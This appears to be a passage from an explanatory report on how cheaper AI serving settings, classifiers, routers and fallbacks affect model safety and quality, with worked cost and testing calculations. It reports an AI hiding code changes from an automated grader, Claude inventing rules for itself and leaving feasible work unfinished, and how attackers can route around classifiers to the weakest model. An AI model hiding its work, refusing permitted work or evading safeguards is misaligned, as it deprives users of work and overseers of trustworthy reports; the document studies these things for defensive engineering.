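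A company can test for this by creating failures on purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model is given the record of a session in which Claude hid code changes from an automated grader, and is asked to summarise the work. The request doesn't mention the changes. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed them 96.2% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also covers how often the model fails to report flawed code. These tests compare models and don't vary the length of the answer, but a company could run them with and without its word limit. If disclosure fell from 96% to 80% under the limit, the company would know that the limit was making the model leave out failures.

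For the refund assistant, staff could test a case where the order lookup returns an error, or one where policy requires a warning about a deadline, and check whether the reply mentions the error or the deadline. They should also check the record of tool calls, because an assistant that skips a lookup at low effort may still write a confident answer.

Shorter replies save so little money that even rare omissions can outweigh the savings. Cutting a reply from 200 tokens to 60 saves $0.0028 at Opus 5.5's output price. If each omitted warning costs the shop $10, one extra omission in about 3,600 replies cancels the saving.

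### Savings that should leave safety unchanged

Prompt caching, batching and standard speculative decoding don't change the model, so in principle they shouldn't make it less safe if the provider has implemented them correctly. A brief comparison with the old service is enough to catch a fault. Semantic caching needs a closer check because it reuses whole answers.

Routers leave each model unchanged but let an attacker reach the weakest one. Suppose planted instructions succeed 10% of the time against the small model and 1% against the large one, and the small model handles 70% of requests. The average success rate is 7.3%, but an attacker whose requests all look easy will reach the small model each time and succeed 10% of the time. The company should test each model on its own and require the weakest to pass.

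### What to test after each change

The table assumes that the company runs the old and new versions on the same requests, in its real harness, and sets its limits before seeing the results. Published numbers aren't a good substitute for the old version's results. For example, Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded 0.54% of the time against Opus 5 with thinking in its July computer tests, but a later comparison on the Transparency Hub puts the figure at 0.18%.

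| Change made | Properties most at risk | Test to run | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort or no reasoning | Resistance to jailbreaks and planted instructions; honesty | Repeated attacks, including long conversations; tasks with a required check | Attack success above the limit, or more skipped checks |
| Higher effort | Scope; resistance to attack if users can see the reasoning | Tasks that tempt the agent to exceed its permissions | Any unauthorised irreversible action |
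| Smaller model | Resistance to planted instructions | Attacks through every source the agent reads, with at least 15 attempts each | Attack success above the limit for any one source |
| Distilled or fine-tuned model | All five | The full safety test, including cases missing from the training data | A confirmed dangerous answer that the old model refused, or any other limit exceeded |
| Quantised weights or stored tokens | Refusal; resistance to jailbreaks | Dangerous and harmless requests, compared one by one | More new dangerous answers than between two runs of the old version |
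| Shorter answers | Honesty; warnings | Deliberate tool failures and cases that require a warning | A missing critical warning, or less disclosure of failures |
| Router or cascade | All five, in the weakest model | The safety test on each model separately | Any model above a limit |
| Caching, batching or standard speculative decoding | None expected | A short comparison, plus a check that customers' data stay separate | A repeatable difference, or one customer's data in another's answer |

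A company should also run these tests with its safeguards on. Anthropic's strongest protections reduced successful browsing attacks on Opus 4.8 to 0.08% with or without thinking, so a difference between two settings may disappear in the finished product. The cost of running such protections can offset part of the saving.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a version is safe. After its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that it is still hard to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release.

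Even a very small rise in the rate of violations matters when an agent handles many tasks. Suppose a cheaper setting raises the rate of serious violations from 0.1% to 0.2%. Over ten million tasks, that means 10,000 more incidents, yet it would lower the Princeton safety score by only 0.001. If the setting saves one cent per task, the company saves $100,000, or $10 for each additional incident. The change loses money if an average incident costs the company more than $10, and this calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

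An ordinary test would probably miss the rise. In 1,000 tasks, the company would expect one violation at the old setting and two at the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 23,500 tasks at each setting. It would need far fewer if it knew which tasks lead to violations. If all violations come from the riskiest 1% of tasks, the rates among those tasks are 10% and 20%, and testing about 200 of them at each setting is enough.

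## Paying for safeguards from the same budget

Besides safety testing, providers pay to run safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for dangerous content, and may also pay for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. All these expenses raise the cost per successful task, but that measure leaves out most of the harm they prevent. If a classifier adds 23.7% to the computation, switching it off cuts the computation per task by 19%. The number of successful tasks may also rise, because the classifier no longer blocks harmless requests.

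Thorough testing is hardest to justify for a small company. Detecting whether a cheaper setting doubles the rate of rare violations takes 47,000 tasks, which would cost $14,100 at $0.30 each. If that setting saves one cent per task, the refund shop would need almost 12 years to earn that back at 10,000 requests a month, so a team judged only on work per dollar would skip the test.

A company can avoid this by first deciding what rate of successful attacks it will accept and which tests every release must pass, then looking for the cheapest system that qualifies. It may still have to pay more for a system it can supervise. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model thinking for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but at a higher inference cost. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax".

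### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on what screening costs. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. Another model writes their training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden content called the "constitution".

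In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested.

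A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these costs had limited the first system's use in practice. They compared four designs, including a rebuilt version of that system. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computation (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
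|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One large classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last design would add about 1% more computation if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

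The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rebuilt old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new design. The last row's advantage in robustness is also uncertain, because it is based on a single serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. A system as weak as the old design would have done that well by chance about 12% of the time. The saving in computation is much too large to be due to chance.

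### How a two-stage check saves money

The cheaper designs are cascades of classifiers, in which the expensive check reads only what the light one flags:

**cost of screening = cost of first check + share flagged × cost of second check**

Suppose the second check costs 100 units per exchange. The small classifier that Cunningham and colleagues first used cost about a third as much and flagged about 10% of traffic. The probe that replaced it cost almost nothing and flagged 5.5%.

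| | Large classifier on everything | Small classifier first | Probe first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of first check | – | 33 | About 0 |
| Share that gets the expensive check | 100% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Average cost per exchange | 100 | 43 | 5.5 |

When the small classifier runs first, that first check accounts for 77% of the total cost. Flagging 5.5% instead of 10% would lower the total only from 43 to 39, so almost all further savings had to come from a cheaper first check.

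The probe takes little compute because it reuses internal activations that the protected model has already calculated while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the large classifier, so the system combines both scores for the exchanges it passes on. Customers of a closed model can't build such a probe because they don't have access to the model's activations.

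Part of the saving came from a newer large classifier and more efficient software, which cut the cost of a single check to a third. Adding the small classifier in front then cut the remaining cost by slightly less than half.

The first check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything. Out of a million exchanges, the probe flags 55,000 and the system refuses 500, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges still get an answer. A missed attack is more serious because the second check never sees it. If the first check flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

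### The cost of wrongly blocked requests

The shop's slow model costs $0.20 per request, or $2,000 a month for 10,000 requests. Screening them with the first system would add $474. If it wrongly blocked 0.38% of requests and staff handled each for $2, that would add another $76. The newer system would add $20 for screening and at most $10 for wrong blocks, since some of the 0.05% of requests it blocks may be real attacks. For a research company that loses $50 of a scientist's time with each wrong block, the first system's mistakes would cost $1,900, four times as much as the screening.

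Average refusal rates also don't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. A provider can report a tiny overall rate while its classifiers block a chemist several times a day.

A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The table shows a hypothetical classifier that screens a million requests, ten of which are attacks. Each harmless request it blocks costs $2.

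| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Wrong blocks | Cost of each further attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 500 | – |
| Medium | 95% | 4,000 | $14,000 |
| Strict | 98% | 20,000 | About $107,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to the medium one costs $7,000 and stops an average of 0.5 more attacks. The strict setting would make no sense for preventing refund fraud, where an attack might cost the shop $500, but it could easily be worthwhile for preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

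Refusal rates have varied even more widely among real classifiers. A prototype built for maximum robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and an improved version refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues had recalibrated the thresholds and also added more examples of harmless requests and more varied training data. The improved version let through fewer attacks from a sample of earlier ones, although nobody had designed attacks specifically against it. Better training can therefore reduce wrong blocks without letting more attacks through, which moving a threshold alone can't do.

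Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for their final system by capping the rate of wrong blocks on several sets of harmless requests, then choosing the combination that caught the most attacks within those caps. This keeps the product usable, but if customers complain and the company lowers the caps, the classifier will catch fewer attacks. A company that wants to hold safety fixed has to instead set a minimum share of attacks stopped, then reduce wrong blocks as far as that minimum allows.

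### Routing for safety

A provider can also use a router to protect users. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

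By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from GPT-4o users in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the router decided separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

OpenAI also trained the default model itself to respond better. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that training with the help of more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. The company pays for such training once, while routing to a reasoning model adds to the cost of every message that model handles.

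Anthropic's fallback works in the opposite direction, sending flagged requests to a less capable model that could give an attacker less help. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5 and 5.1 pass flagged requests about biology to Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 on sensitive biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers read files and search results as well as the user's message, so a document can trigger a switch. Companies that build on the models have to turn on fallback, or their software gets a refusal instead.

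When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it fell back on almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in August, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still fell back on work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research.

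### What fallback does to scores and bills

A model with fallback has a blended score, because another model answers part of the test, and the size of that part varies by subject. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index and 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 2% of a test of office work.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused, Fable 5 got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond and came second. When Vals counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 got 55.56% and came 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the first score. Across all of Vals' tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer with little scientific work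 could ignore the difference.

Fallback also affects what a customer gets for their money. In September, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $3.76 per task for Fable 5.1 and $2.34 for Opus 5, both at max effort. Fallback models wrote only about 4% of the output tokens in the Fable test, so fallback explains little of the gap. But a toxicology lab that chose Fable, the more expensive model, might get most of its answers from Opus.

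Suppose the lab sends 10,000 new input tokens and needs 1,000 output tokens. This would cost $0.15 with Fable 5.1 and $0.075 with Opus 5. If the biology classifier blocks the request before Fable writes anything, the lab pays $0.10 for the blocked input and then up to $0.075 for the answer from Opus. The total can reach $0.175, more than twice the price of using Opus directly, although Anthropic gives a credit for the lost cache that can lower it. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on Opus, so the lab wouldn't pay twice for every message.

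When Fable 5 came out, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told customers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic didn't charge for input blocked before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such input if it was blocked for involving biology, attempts to copy the model's reasoning or some work on developing frontier models, in order to "disrupt coordinated attacks". It chose the categories with the fewest false alarms. Charging makes repeated attacks more expensive, but customers also pay part of the cost when Anthropic blocks input by mistake.

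### Whether competition erodes safeguards

Some fear that competition will weaken safeguards. A provider pays for them immediately, while much of the harm they prevent would fall on people who aren't its customers. If one company spends less on safeguards and offers lower prices or fewer refusals, others may feel they have to follow.

OpenAI's removal of its router gives this argument some support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan on 11 December 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and a source said that the long waits had reduced the number of daily users. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as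 a quick one, that increase raises the average cost per answer by about half. With the router gone, OpenAI also stopped routing these users to reasoning models when they were in distress.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that its new fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. This may be true, since the company had been training its default models to handle conversations about distress, but it is OpenAI's own assessment. Those conversations were probably a small share of what the router sent to reasoning models, so OpenAI could perhaps have kept sending them there at a fraction of the router's full cost if it had budgeted for them separately.

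Customers also push back against safeguards directly, and Anthropic has twice responded by keeping safeguards but making them less troublesome. It had planned to make Fable less effective at some frontier AI development without telling the user. Willison reported that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced this with a visible fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the later Opus 5 as an answer to complaints about Fable's fallbacks and its refusals of harmless science questions.

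The more optimistic view is that safeguards pay for themselves because customers value a dependable product, as Friar argued for OpenAI. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. On that account, using the less precise classifier let the company start selling its most expensive model earlier. Pressure to cut costs can also lead to better engineering, as when Anthropic reduced its classifiers' overhead from 23.7% to about 1% with no measured loss of robustness.

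OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits both views. People who pay more may get more protection, while a free user in distress brings in little revenue to cover the cost of a slower answer. Customers are more likely to pay for reliability they can notice, such as correct refunds, than for a weapons classifier they notice only when it blocks them. Selling reliability may therefore not fund the safeguards that protect everyone else.

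Public evidence shows that companies have made safeguards cheaper and narrower, but rarely whether the safeguards also became weaker. Cunningham and colleagues did publish attack results alongside their savings. For Fable 5's biology update, Anthropic announced the 85% fall in fallbacks and said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no rates of missed attacks before and after the change.

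## Releasing a cheaper version and noticing lost quality

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, that should have saved users time or tokens. Each made the tool worse, and the company took between 4 and 34 days to undo them. Anthropic explained the problems in a report on 23 April.

### Three changes to Claude Code

| | Lower default effort | Discarded reasoning | Word limit |
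|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 4 March to 7 April | 26 March to 10 April | 16 to 20 April |
| Motive | Waits so long that the screen seemed frozen | Quicker, cheaper return to idle sessions | Opus 4.7 wrote too much |
| Tests beforehand | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits on most tasks | Passed code reviews and automated tests | No loss in several weeks of testing |
| What users noticed | Claude seemed less intelligent | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and used up usage limits faster | No distinct symptom in Anthropic's report |
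| Fix | High effort again, and xhigh for Opus 4.7 | A corrected version | Removal of the instruction |

Anthropic knew about the first loss in advance. Its tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable than high effort, but avoided the longest waits and made subscribers' usage limits last longer. The company explained the change in a message in the product, but misjudged how much users would mind.

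The second change went wrong because of a bug. When a user returns to a session after an hour, its text has left the cache and counts as new input again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on an extreme example, a session with 900,000 tokens. To save tokens, Anthropic wanted to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner.

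Staff had trouble reproducing this bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of their tests. They took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions.

The word limit restricted Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found the loss of quality only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, the limit reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it may not explain the whole loss.

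Some users doubted the stated motives, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that "latency" was an excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic could have had both motives, since less reasoning shortens the wait and also frees its processors, while a subscriber pays the same fee either way. The report gives no figure for what Anthropic saved, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

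### Most users kept the default

After the first complaints, Anthropic added a startup notice and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thought. Most users still stayed at medium effort. Some may have been content, but enough customers asked for high effort by default that Anthropic made the change.

In practice, most users kept the default. Free ChatGPT users did too, and under 1% of them used reasoning models until a router began choosing for them. Suppose a cheaper default saves $0.02 per request but adds one error per 100 requests, and each error costs $10. The net loss is $0.08 per request. If nine in ten users keep the default, offering the old setting as an option recovers only a tenth of that loss. A product team should therefore judge a default almost as if it were the only setting.

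A cheaper default can also be better than the model it replaces. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that free users would get the small GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a button for harder questions. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Luna gave 62% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the larger Sol gave 68% fewer. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are accurate, free users get about a fifth more responses with a factual error than they would with Sol.

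### The serving faults of 2025

Claude had also given worse answers in August and September 2025, for different reasons. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that serve the models, and states that the company will "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load".

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for very long prompts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

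The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally made nonsensical tokens very probable, so a Thai word might appear in an English reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. The other sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Anthropic confirmed this second bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It reversed the changes behind both bugs between 2 and 12 September, and finished correcting the routing on 18 September.

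By Anthropic's account, none of this was an attempt to save money at the expense of quality. But several of the bugs came from measures meant to improve efficiency. The nonsensical tokens came from a performance optimisation, and the discarded ones from an approximate method of ranking tokens that Anthropic had adopted for speed. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The deleted reasoning in 2026 also resulted from a bug in an efficiency measure.

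### Why users could not tell the difference

Users see only the answers, so they can't tell whether careless code came from a model that reasoned for less time, lost its earlier reasoning or ran on the wrong server. Models also write some careless code when they are working normally. In both years, several faults affected different groups of users on different dates, so users' reports contradicted each other.

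Even Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations in 2025 missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Detailed logs don't necessarily reveal the cause either. In 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code after less reading. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy of her analysis posted by benvanik, links the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning. Cherny, who posts as bcherny, replied that this update changed only the display. InfoQ notes that the symptoms fit the three causes Anthropic later identified, so Laurenzo probably found a real decline but attributed it to the wrong cause.

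Anthropic's list of causes may also be incomplete. Cherny found that every request in five sessions submitted by another user was set to high effort, but that Claude produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, which is not one of the three causes in Anthropic's report.

People can also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. It uses only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.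 The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024, so voters had not changed their minds about which model was better.

The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, and Chen and colleagues couldn't check this directly because the records contain no prompt text. But the rise persisted when they controlled for language and several measures of difficulty. Using votes on other unchanged models as a reference removed most of it, cutting the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

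More complaints are therefore weak evidence that a model has got worse, but a company can't dismiss them, as the spring of 2026 showed. The shop could tell the two cases apart by mixing some of the old version's replies into the ones staff rate, without saying which is which. If ratings fall equally for both versions, the staff have become stricter.

### OpenAI's search for a cause

OpenAI received similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, after launching GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the Codex team reported that an investigation had found several small causes but no single large one (Tibo, 2025). Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. Codex also lost accuracy each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions relied on such summaries. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence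 in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

To investigate, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers used. The team also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and connected each complaint to the hardware that had handled the request.

OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security measure that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October, four weeks before it published its findings. The measure changed the environment in which Codex ran other programs, and some of them fell back to another way of working. Fitch says the fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in public releases on certain setups. He reported it, with benchmarks, in January 2026. This is Fitch's own account, but the fault he describes resembles Anthropic's trouble with idle sessions, because both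 depended on conditions that the company's tests rarely reproduced.

### Why small losses escape testing

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and its cheaper replacement on 77%. A test with 200 tasks per version has only about an 11% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. About one time in four, the worse version will score at least as well as the old one. The number of tasks needed per version is roughly:

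**tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% requires about 2,900 tasks per version.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce this number, because only the tasks on which they disagree reveal which is better:

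**paired tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of tasks with different outcomes ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Suppose the old version alone solves 6% of the tasks and the new version alone solves 3%. The outcomes then differ on 9% of tasks, and the test needs about 780 tasks. Pairing helps most when agents get consistent results on each task. If each version instead has the same chance of success on every task, the outcomes will differ on about 34% of tasks and the test will again need 2,900 tasks.

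At $0.30 per attempt and $2.06 per staff decision, testing two separate sets of 2,900 requests would cost the refund shop nearly $14,000, while the paired test of 780 would cost about $2,100. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month and each error costs $10, a three-point fall would cost it $3,000 a month. The paired test is therefore worth its price if there is a serious chance of such a loss.

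Smaller losses are impractical to detect. A saving of $0.02 per request disappears if errors rise by 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that change from an 80% success rate would take about 630,000 separate tasks per version. The shop can instead calculate the largest loss its test doesn't rule out. If the two versions succeed equally often on 780 paired requests but disagree on 9% of them, the true loss could still be about 2.1 points, or $0.21 per request. Based on this test alone, switching is safe only if it saves more than that.

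### A release procedure

The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest the following procedure for releasing a cheaper version.

1. Before testing, set the largest loss of quality that the saving would justify and the safety tests that the new version must pass.
2. Change one thing at a time. Anthropic introduced the word limit on the same day as a new model. Its lower default effort and its caching bug overlapped for almost two weeks.
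3. Remove each new line of the prompt in turn and rerun the tests. Anthropic has promised a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, run separately on each model.
4. Compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, using the exact build that customers will get. The tasks should include long sessions and ones that the user has left and resumed.
5. Release the new version to a small random share of users and record which version handled each request. If the shop takes half a month to notice a three-point loss, it loses $1,500 with a full release and $75 with a 5% one.
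6. Sort user reports by version. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute. As the founder Drew Breunig remarked, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.
7. Keep the old version ready and decide in advance what would trigger a return to it. A customer who rents a model can do this only while the provider still sells the old version.

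A gradual release limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. In 2025 Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but the three bugs got through because its evaluations weren't sensitive enough. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. After the 2026 episode, it also promised longer trial periods for any change that might make Claude less capable.

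### What providers disclose

In its April 2026 report, Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models. This promise doesn't cover the software and settings around a model. Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly worse results when it lowered the default effort, though it did tell users. Changes to a system prompt are easier to miss. One commenter quoted by InfoQ considered it deceptive to publish benchmark results obtained with one prompt and then change it.

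Less than two months later, Anthropic did deliberately weaken some answers by placing hidden limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development. It soon replaced them with a visible fallback. iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) dates the hidden limits to the first two days after the June launch. The possible methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic had announced the policy, but users could not see when it applied. Willison also quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes longer. Researchers accused the company of what the headline of Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude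 Fable 5*, called "secret sabotage".

That history made later denials harder to believe. In late November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially in AI research. Anthropic's spokesman, Edwin Arbus, denied it and blamed excessive caution, saying that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them too strictly. iXBT also cites the system card of Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In programming tests, Mythos left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Nothing suggests that Anthropic accepted this to save money, but a customer looking only at the cost per attempt could mistake the early stops for greater efficiency.

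OpenAI's customers had a different complaint that autumn. ASCII.jp's *ChatGPTの利用枠が“異常な速さ”で減る？* described subscribers' reports from late October that Codex and ChatGPT Work were using up their allowances unusually fast. One said a full allowance had lasted 4 minutes and 21 seconds, and another calculated that the rate of use had risen about 5.6-fold. The cause was unclear, and ASCII.jp could find no statement from OpenAI. If the reports are right, these customers got less work per dollar, even if the answers were as good as before. In August, The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) had collected similar complaints about Perplexity, DeepSeek and Gemini, but its sources were unverified Reddit posts.

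Some model changes are documented where few users will look. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, cites an OpenAI help page on how ChatGPT switches to a smaller model when users reach the message limit, and claims that the screen showed no sign of the switch. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passes some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku, which users can see only in a detailed log. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating" on its models, so scores for an already launched model may differ slightly from those published earlier.

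Status pages are little help in detecting lost quality, because they mostly report failed requests. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (27 November 2026) reports a rise in request errors, though its title could suggest worse answers. The company had a fix within minutes.

Outside trackers can fill part of this gap. aiscroll's *Smart Only at Launch?* cites MarginLab's tracker, where GPT-5.4's success rate in Codex fell from 58% to 50% between 6 and 9 March 2026. The published margins of error match a sample of 50 tasks. Comparing two samples of that size reliably detects only falls of about 27 points or more, so this 8-point drop could easily be chance.

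*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a far more sensitive method, which repeatedly asks a model for a single token and checks whether the average probabilities the model assigns have changed. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, it works only if the provider returns these probabilities, and it can't show whether the model has become better or worse.

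A tracker of this kind that tested Anthropic's developer interface would also have detected no change in March and April 2026, because all three changes were in the products built on top of that interface. To notice such a change, a customer has to regularly run a fixed set of its own tasks through the whole product, with the same settings its staff use.
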